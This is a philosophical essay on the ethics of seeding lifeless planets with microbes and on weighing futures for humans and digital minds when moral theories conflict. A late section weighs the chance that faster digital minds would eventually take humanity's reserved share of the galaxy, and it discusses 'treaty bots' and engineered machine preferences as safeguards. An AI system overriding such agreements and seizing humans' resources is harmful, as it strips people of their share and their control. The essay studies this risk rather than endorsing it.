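A planet that looks lifeless might still have life. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* (2022) lists four dangers that Christopher McKay, Paul Davies and Simon Worden identify. Native life might be too scarce to detect, or might give off signs that we don't recognise. A comet that seeded a barren planet might later contaminate an inhabited one. Even if the introduced organisms never attacked native ones, they might use up what the native organisms needed to live.

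Gros would have the probe abort its mission if it could detect life from orbit, and would leave the entire system alone if it contained complex life. He is less strict about bacteria. We kill them by the billion when we brush our teeth, he says, but alien bacteria might have descendants worth caring about. He suggests it could be right to send more complex cells to a few planets with bacteria if there were billions of others where bacteria could evolve undisturbed.

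Mautner would aim for young solar systems, where life has probably not had time to begin. That protects existing organisms but not those that would have arisen later. He also asks whether we should accept the certain end of our family of life to avoid a small chance of interfering with another. That chance grows with the number of missions. If each of 300 targets has a 1% chance of hidden life, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them has some. Mautner also replies that the two kinds of life might merge, and that "life will benefit" whatever happens. An impartial biocentrist could accept three damaged planets in return for 297 living ones, but she would have to count the damage as a loss, since ignoring it would favor our own form of life.

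McKay and his colleagues mention a "kill switch" that could destroy the new organisms if a planet turned out to have native life. Somebody, or some reliable machine, would have to be there to use it, and a comet as fast as 2I/Borisov, which passed through our solar system in 2019, would take about 40,000 years to travel as far as Alpha Centauri.

### Animals nobody will look after

O'Brien (2021), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that if sentient animals evolve on a planet seeded with life, they will probably suffer a great deal, because natural selection causes much of the suffering on Earth and would work the same way there. Organisms reproduce until they run short of food or space, and then compete with and eat one another.

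Sivula illustrates how severe the competition can be with the bullfrog, which lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs in a breeding season. If the number of frogs stays the same, a pair that breeds only once leaves, on average, two offspring that live to breed, so at least 5,998 of its eggs fail. Many die before they can feel anything, but many others starve or are eaten. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* adds that pain is useful because it teaches animals to avoid injury, and cites evidence that punishment guides behaviour more effectively than reward.

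As Sivula says, it is still an open question whether suffering outweighs happiness in the wild. Nobody knows how pleasant an ordinary day is for a trout, or whether a newly hatched one feels anything. O'Brien's second argument depends less on the answer. He thinks anyone who creates sentient beings has duties to them, much as parents do, and that people who send out microbes can't fulfil these duties. Most of us would condemn a couple who planned to have a child and leave her in a forest, even if abandoned children enjoyed slightly more pleasure than pain.

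One could object that the senders are hardly parents, since hundreds of millions of years of evolution would separate them from the first animal, and we don't blame our own ancestors for failing to look after us. But our ancestors could reasonably leave that to later generations because human children, unlike newly hatched fish, usually have somebody to look after them. If the senders can predict that trillions of animals will have nobody, distance in time doesn't seem to excuse them.

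Another objection is that if it is wrong to create wild animals on other planets, we ought to get rid of those on Earth. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* replies that we can think it wrong to conceive a child we intend to abandon without thinking that we should kill orphans. Animals that already exist generally try to stay alive, but no animal loses anything if we leave a barren planet barren.

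The argument about suffering applies to some missions much more than others. Weak biocentrists want complex life, so they would send cells with nuclei and choose planets where complex life has time to evolve, which makes suffering more likely. Strong biocentrists are content with bacteria, so they could send only bacteria, and only to planets that will become uninhabitable within a few hundred million years. On Earth, bacteria took far longer than that to give rise to anything that could feel pain. Such a mission would keep a world alive for a very long time with little risk of suffering. Strong biocentrists who aren't interested in it may want animals, not just life of any kind.

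### Estimating the value

In *To seed or not to seed*, Sandberg and Soryl (2025) try to estimate the ethical value of directed panspermia. Centauri Dreams describes several of their inputs. A one-kilogram container could carry enough freeze-dried bacterial spores. One species, when dried and frozen, can survive as much radiation as it would receive on Earth in hundreds of millions of years. Genetic changes might speed up evolution on the new planet about a thousandfold, so that a process that took a billion years on Earth would take a million. Because the universe is expanding, about three galaxies, with perhaps a billion habitable planets, pass permanently out of our reach each year.

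Whether seeding lifeless worlds is good depends on the moral theory. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg says that one of him and Soryl leans towards biocentrism and the other towards welfarism, the view that only welfare matters. A biocentrist would see seeding as close to a duty, but on the welfarist view it could turn a dead but peaceful planet into a "suffering machine". Both recommend a temporary moratorium until people can predict the long-term results well enough to make a decision that is defensible under different moral views.

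A rough formula shows how easily the answer can change. Let *L* be the value of having life on a planet at all, *p* the chance that sentient animals evolve, and *W* their total welfare if they do. Mautner hopes that some seeded planets will also produce civilisations, so let *c* be the chance of that and *C* the value of the civilisation. The expected value of seeding the planet is then

*L* + *pW* + *cC*

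With made-up figures, we get:

| *L* | *p* | *W* | *c* | *C* | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | −10 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 0 | 50% | −10 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 50% | −10 | 1% | 1,000 | 5 |
| 0 | 50% | −10 | 1% | −1,000 | −15 |

In the last two rows, whether seeding is good or terrible depends on a one per cent chance that a civilisation arises, and the senders would have no influence over what that civilisation was like. Someone who values life for its own sake can still support seeding in the first row, where animals are unlikely.

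### Acting now or waiting

If we don't seed a planet now, we can still seed it later. But once life has covered a planet, it may last for billions of years, and probably nobody will be able to remove it. This is a good reason to wait, unless waiting means losing the chance.

Sandberg says that we are under cosmic time pressure, but the three galaxies that move out of reach each year are at the limit of what a craft could reach at almost the speed of light. Gros's probes would be far slower and would visit stars in our own galaxy, which isn't expanding, so they would lose no targets this way. Sivula's worry that humanity may not survive is more serious. He cites Ord's estimate of a one in six chance that we won't survive the next century, and he thinks no other species on Earth is likely to spread life in our place.

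Suppose seeding is worth either +100 or −100, and after a century of research we would know which. If we are 50% confident that it is good, seeding now has an expected value of 0. Waiting has an expected value of about 42, because we have a five in six chance of surviving the century and a one in two chance of then going ahead. On these figures, we should seed now only if we are more than 86% confident that it is good. The threshold would be lower if research taught us little, and higher if the possible harm were greater than the possible benefit. O'Brien's arguments make that much confidence hard to justify.

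The philosopher Tony Milligan thinks we would need to know that our bacteria posed no significant threat, but could accept weaker evidence if our own survival became less likely. This would suit people who see seeding as a last resort, since they could prepare the probes and hold them back. It would not address the concern about suffering, because our desperation would not make the animals' lives any better.

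A moratorium would also have to bind everybody. Sandberg expects small countries and wealthy individuals to become able to afford missions, and Mautner thinks small groups could easily launch them from space colonies. If a hundred groups had the means and each had only a 2% chance of deciding to go ahead, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did.

### Sending caretakers

Most of these objections assume that the microbes travel alone. If intelligent beings went too, they could study a planet for centuries before releasing anything, and stop if they found native life. They could bring mature ecosystems, as Owe recommends, instead of waiting hundreds of millions of years for evolution. They could choose species that have few young and look after them, treat diseases, and limit numbers with contraceptives. They could also carry out the duties that O'Brien thinks creators can't fulfil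 from a distance, though looking after every fish in an ocean would still be a lot of work. Tomasik has long urged people to look for kinder alternatives before they create ecosystems like ours, and caretakers could choose one, such as forests without animals.

With caretakers who were able and willing to do these things, a welfarist could support the project, and a biocentrist would have living worlds with somebody to protect them. But the caretakers might lose interest in the animals, die out, or build factory farms. Owe lists reducing suffering among the challenges for her plan, and admits that a future of hybrid beings and new ecosystems could bring "utter horror". Until there are caretakers we have good reason to trust, the most defensible mission is the strong biocentrist's, which would put only bacteria on worlds that won't last long enough for animals to evolve.

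The need for caretakers gives people who love life a reason to want humanity to survive, but only as a means of looking after other living things. Kind and competent aliens would do as well. So would machines, which might be better suited to a journey of ten thousand years and a job that lasts millions of years. A biocentrist who cared only about the forests would choose whoever was best at looking after them. Mautner would want biological beings to stay in charge even if machines were better caretakers.

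## How to compare futures when moral theories disagree

Mautner would want living things to fill the galaxy, Shiller would want happy machines, and Frick would want humanity to survive regardless of what other beings existed. Someone who finds all three views partly convincing still has to decide what to hope for. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and a person's degree of confidence in a theory is their credence in it.

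### Five futures

Suppose she compares five futures for our galaxy. Humans could have it to themselves, conscious machines could replace them, or the two could share it, with 1% of the resources going to humans. Humanity could also seed the planets with microbes and then die out, or die out and leave nothing alive. Assume that nobody dies violently in any of these futures, that humans and machines both have good lives, and that the machines get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources.

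The scores below are illustrative. In each column, the best of the five futures according to one theory scores 100, and the worst scores 0.

| Future | Total view | Person-affecting view | Final value of humanity | Biocentrism | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 0.1 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Successors alone | 100 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Both together | 99 | 100 | 90 | 30 | 100 |
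| Seeded life without minds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| No life | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the total view's scores follow from the assumptions, and the others are guesses. On the person-affecting view, the scores depend on how people now alive would fare. They do best in the shared future, where machines might cure their diseases and they could still have grandchildren, and worst if they grow old with nobody to look after them. Someone who values humanity for its own sake might like the shared future slightly less than a purely human one, because humans would have less say in it. A biocentrist would see a galaxy of machines as mostly lifeless.

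Every other future scores at least as high as the empty galaxy in every column and higher in at least one. Anyone who accepts these scores can therefore reject the empty galaxy without choosing a theory, though she still has to choose among the other four futures. If the lives were miserable, several scores would be negative and she could no longer reject the empty galaxy this way.

### Going by the likeliest theory

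Suppose her credence is 30% in the total view, 10% in biocentrism, and 20% in each of the others. If she followed the theory she finds most plausible, she would choose successors alone. Newberry and Ord (2021) explain the problem with this rule in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Say a man is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true and 10% sure of egoism. If he divides his 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, each gets 9%, so egoism becomes his most plausible single theory and he ends up living as an egoist.

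She could instead choose the future that is most likely to be best. This is the shared future, which is best according to two theories with a combined credence of 40%. But this rule ignores how much is at stake. Newberry and Ord describe Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most, and she is 40% confident that only human welfare matters. She also has some credence in theories on which the welfare of pigs, or of pigs and clams, matters too, and in one that forbids eating pork. The linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But the curry is probably a better choice, because choosing it by mistake would only lose her a little pleasure, which is less serious than wrongly having an animal killed for her dinner.

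### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a rule that takes the stakes into account. A theory's choiceworthiness score for an option measures how strongly the theory supports choosing it. We multiply each score by our credence in the theory and add up the results:

expected choiceworthiness = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

where *p* is the credence in each theory and *v* is the option's score on it. This treats moral uncertainty much as we treat uncertainty about the weather. If we use the scores in the table as they stand, the shared future gets 91, successors alone 53, and humans alone 46.

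However, using these scores unchanged assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally on every theory, and there is no obvious reason why it should. Suppose that making a living person happier is equally important on the total view and the person-affecting view. Much more is then at stake on the total view, because it also counts trillions of future lives. The next table shows the results if we multiply all the total view's scores by 1,000, and if we multiply them by 10,000 but reduce our credence in that view to 1%, dividing the rest among the other theories in the same proportions as before.

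| Future | Equal ranges | Total view × 1,000 | Total view × 10,000, credence 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 46 | 76 | 75 |
| Successors alone | 53 | 30,023 | 10,033 |
| Both together | 91 | 29,761 | 9,986 |
| Seeded life without minds | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| No life | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, a theory that she is 99% sure is false determines the result. Newberry and Ord call this problem fanaticism. Their example is a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Someone who thought this theory very unlikely might still have to arrange her whole life around not killing insects.

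One response is to give every theory equal influence. The equal ranges in the first column are a simple way of doing this. Newberry and Ord report that researchers who compared such methods preferred to equalise the variance of the scores, a measure of their spread. On these figures, the shared future also ranks first by that method.

But equalising also has odd results, because adding a future nobody would choose can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose we add a sixth future, in which humanity is gone and the machines are as miserable as they would otherwise have been happy. Suppose also that it scores −100 on the total view and 0 on the other theories. If we rescale the total view's scores to run from 0 to 100 again, successors alone still gets 100, but humans alone rises from 0.1 to about 50. The expected score of humans alone becomes 61, which puts it ahead of successors alone,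 still at 53. The shared future still comes first, so the reversal doesn't affect a choice among all five original futures, but it matters if sharing is impossible.

### A parliament of theories

Bostrom suggested another approach in 2006 and developed it with Ord. We imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and we do what they decide. Multiplying a theory's scores by a million doesn't give it more delegates, so a theory with a 1% credence can't determine the decision just because its scores are huge.

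Under ordinary majority voting, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. If our delegates voted without negotiating, there would be a 40% chance of the shared future, a 30% chance of successors alone, a 20% chance of humans alone, and a 10% chance of seeded life. Most of them can do better than this lottery by agreeing on the shared future in advance:

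| Theory | Delegates | Lottery | Both together | Both, with 10% of planets kept for other life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 30 | 70 | 99 | 89 |
| Person-affecting view | 20 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Final value of humanity | 20 | 59 | 90 | 90 |
| Biocentrism | 10 | 33 | 30 | 37 |
| Variety | 20 | 70 | 100 | 100 |

The biocentrists would refuse the plain shared future, since the lottery is worth slightly more to them. But delegates may also propose new options. If the machines give up a tenth of the galaxy's planets for seeded life, everybody does better than in the lottery. Delegates can often agree on mixed futures because they want different things. Those who hold the total view want as many resources as possible, those who value humanity need only enough for it to flourish, and the biocentrists are content with planets where nobody else wants to live.

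The deal has to be binding because, if everyone else voted for the compromise, the 30 total-view delegates could raise their own expected score from 89 to 92 by switching their votes to successors alone.

*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) drops the voting and treats the problem purely as a bargain. It uses a version of the mathematician John Nash's solution, which picks the agreement that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without a deal, with larger parties counting for more. Applied to the size of the reserve, this method gives a best size of about 11% of the planets, if we take the lottery as what happens without a deal and assume that the reserve makes no difference to the other three groups.

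The answer depends heavily on what would happen without a deal. If the machines would keep everything, the total-view delegates would already have their best outcome, so they would have no reason to negotiate. Before the bargaining starts, someone using this method has to decide how much respect to give the theories she doubts.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) gives imaginary bargainers shares of our resources in proportion to our credences in the moral theories they represent. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant point out in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already give away billions of dollars in something like this way, splitting their money between causes that different moral views recommend. With a 20% credence in humanity's final value, dividing the galaxy this way would give the delegates for that view a fifth of the stars. They could trade most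 of these for a guarantee that nobody would disturb the rest. One can object that being 20% confident in a theory is no reason to give it 20% of everything, but a proportional split is at least an easy starting point for trade to understand.

### Sharing with digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom recommend a mixed future for similar reasons. They compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. On the total view, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view it may be more than 90% as good as the first, because digital minds would make the world much richer. They therefore favor trying to make the third policy more likely, even if that makes both of the others less likely.

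Even 0.01% of a galaxy of 100 billion stars is ten million stars. Reserving this share for humans also does better than the table's 1% share when the total view's stakes are high. With a 1% share, successors alone overtook the shared future once we had multiplied the total view's scores by about 127. With a 0.01% share, and the other scores unchanged, the multiplier would have to be about 12,700.

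Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest several minimum shares. One is a quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each person. If a billion galaxies like ours are within reach, each person would get 100,000 stars, and everyone's shares together would use less than a thousandth of one per cent of the accessible universe, leaving the rest for the total view. They think there is also a plausible, though weaker, case for giving present-day humanity around 10% of everything. They add that the total view values welfare equally whenever and wherever it occurs, so people could satisfy it mainly with distant galaxies in the far future. Humans could keep the solar system and its neighbours, where they would probably prefer to live.

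*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain the 90% figure. Presumably they think that extra wealth makes little difference to people who already have everything they need. But Bostrom has suggested elsewhere that future technology might offer people new and expensive ways to be much happier. The figure also depends on a particular human point of view. Someone who wants there to be as many happy *humans* as possible would lose nearly everything under the third policy, so they would have no reason to call it a compromise.

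### Whether a small share would be safe or fair

Shulman and Bostrom think it is easy to describe a future in which both groups do well, but harder to stop one group from trampling the other later. Humans would be a tiny minority among beings who thought much faster and could use humanity's ten million stars more efficiently.

Speed makes this worse. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened as often in digital time as they do in ours, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. If digital society ran 1,000 times as fast as ours and had one upheaval per century of its own time, a human would face one every five weeks, or 800 in an 80-year lifetime. Even if the risk of losing the human share were only one in a thousand per ordinary century, the share would have less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting a million years.

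They suggest that AI might also solve this problem with "treaty bots" that people design to enforce an agreement permanently. If two sides don't trust each other, they could build the bot together, or the less skilled side could design it and the more skilled side could inspect it. But the first approach fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't detect, and the second fails if the less skilled side can't build a good enough bot. Humans would eventually be the less skilled side, so they would need to make these arrangements early.

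On the figures above, the delegates who value humanity should reject the shared future if they think there is more than about a 65% chance that the machines would end up taking everything. Below that level, an insecure share is still better for them than no agreement. Without a deal, they would face some of the same danger, because the lottery also includes the shared future.

The machines might also find the arrangement unfair. If there were ten billion humans and a billion billion machines, a human share of 0.01% would make each human 10,000 times as rich as each machine. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to protecting minorities who are expensive to support, such as "the elderly, the disabled, the white rhinos, and the British Royal Family". In discussing basic incomes, *Questions about and Objections* similarly notes that many countries pay disability benefits and few people think this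 discriminates against everyone else. Greater need could justify giving humans enough to live well, but it could hardly justify giving them ten million stars, which would seem more like a privilege of the kind the Royal Family has.

Designers could make machines that were happy with the arrangement. Shulman and Bostrom admit that this might seem as objectionable as genetically engineering children to be devoted to their parents. They answer that a programmer has to give a machine some preferences, whereas parents can leave their child's alone. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the machines' approval would be weak evidence that the arrangement was fair. They also warn that engineered consent isn't a reliable safeguard.

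### Keeping the choice open

All these methods treat the choice as final. But if humans survive, they can later create successors, seed planets, or do neither. After extinction, nobody is left to decide. The value of being able to choose later, with better information, is called option value.

The first row of the table assumed that humans would keep the galaxy to themselves forever. Suppose instead that they wait a few centuries while they study the alternatives, with an 80% chance of then creating a shared future and a 20% chance of dying out first. On equal ranges, waiting is worth about 73, compared with 53 for handing everything to successors now. Someone who held only the total view and was certain that the machines would be happy should still hand over immediately, because waiting is worth about 79 on that view, compared with 100 for handing over. But she should wait if she thought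 both that there was more than a 21% chance that the machines would feel nothing and that waiting would let people prevent this.

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz examine how much option value survival has for someone who adds up welfare over the very long term. Suppose settling space is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, while staying home and extinction are both worth 0. If future people always found out whether settlement would be bad, and stayed home if so, survival would be worth 50. But to stay home for moral reasons, they would need good enough values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, and enough self-control and coordination to stop everyone from leaving. If each of these has an independent 70% chance, they would have about a one-in-three chance of staying home when settlement would be bad, and survival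 would be worth about 17.

Even that is probably too hopeful, because the chance that people hold back depends on how bad the future would be. People wise enough to stay at home would probably have settled space fairly kindly. The worst futures would mostly be controlled by cruel or indifferent beings, who are the least likely to hold back. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore think the option is least useful for avoiding the worst futures. In a model where they were 90% confident that the future's value lay between −0.9 and 0.9, the option added only 0.07.

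Brauner and Grosse-Holz have other reasons for thinking that human survival is good. Future people will probably have powerful technology and at least some concern for others. Their aims may have nothing to do with ours, but are much less likely to be exactly opposed to them. Many people would like to create happy minds, for instance, and very few would set out to create miserable ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that such deliberate efforts could matter more than accidental harm. They add that work to prevent extinction also prevents smaller disasters, which might leave the survivors with worse values, and encourages countries to cooperate.

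They are less sure what follows from simply extending today's world into space. Their model gave a positive result when they weighted each animal's welfare by its number of neurons, and a negative one when they used the square root of that number. A human has about 86 billion neurons, so an animal with a million would count for about 1/86,000 as much as a human on the first method and 1/293 as much on the second. The second method therefore gives the suffering of small wild animals far more influence on the result.

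### Whether future people would use the option well

A longtermist critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz accepts that later generations will probably know more about ethics than we do. They might therefore make a better future than we would, but that doesn't mean the future will be good. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering that humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was still to come. Any civilisation that spreads through space will tend to have values that favour spreading. Its members could reflect carefully and sincerely and still approve of creating more life when they ought to stop. Survival keeps choices open, but settling many star systems would make it very hard to stop afterwards.

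The critic also thinks that bad things are easier to make than good ones. If a good life needs friendship, knowledge and variety as well as pleasure, while a bad one needs only pain, a careless civilisation could easily produce a lot of misery and little of value. People who share Yudkowsky's view that a good future needs many ingredients have particular reason to worry about this.

Much of the critic's case depends on giving severe suffering special weight. One argument for doing so comes from Arrhenius's Very Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, a large population of wonderfully happy people who never suffer is worse than a world with an even larger population in torment, provided that world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Many people who can accept the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion find this one much harder to accept. MacAskill and colleagues add an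 argument from moral uncertainty. Relieving suffering matters more than creating happiness on some plausible theories, equally on others, and less on no reasonable theory. A person who is unsure which theory is right should therefore give suffering at least slightly more weight.

Suppose we give a 10% credence to the view that only preventing suffering matters, and reduce our credences in the other theories in proportion. On this view, an empty galaxy scores 100, as do seeded microbes if no animals ever evolve from them, and the three futures with minds score 0. With equal ranges, the shared future still wins, by 82 to 23 for seeded microbes. But if we multiply the new theory's scores by seven, the microbes win. Anyone who lets the total view dominate because of the enormous happiness at stake has to explain why enormous suffering shouldn't dominate in the same way.

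The critic does not conclude that anyone should try to cause extinction. Attempts could cause other disasters and would betray people with different values, and most moral theories condemn them. The critic would rather altruists work to make the future less cruel than to make it more likely to exist. Delegates who want humanity to survive could agree to much of this, since humans can flourish without torturing anyone. Shulman and Bostrom would also include safeguards against the mass production of misery in any compromise, even if these left humans somewhat worse off. On the total view, a happy galaxy might outweigh the suffering of a few tormented minds, but preventing that suffering would probably require only a small sacrifice.
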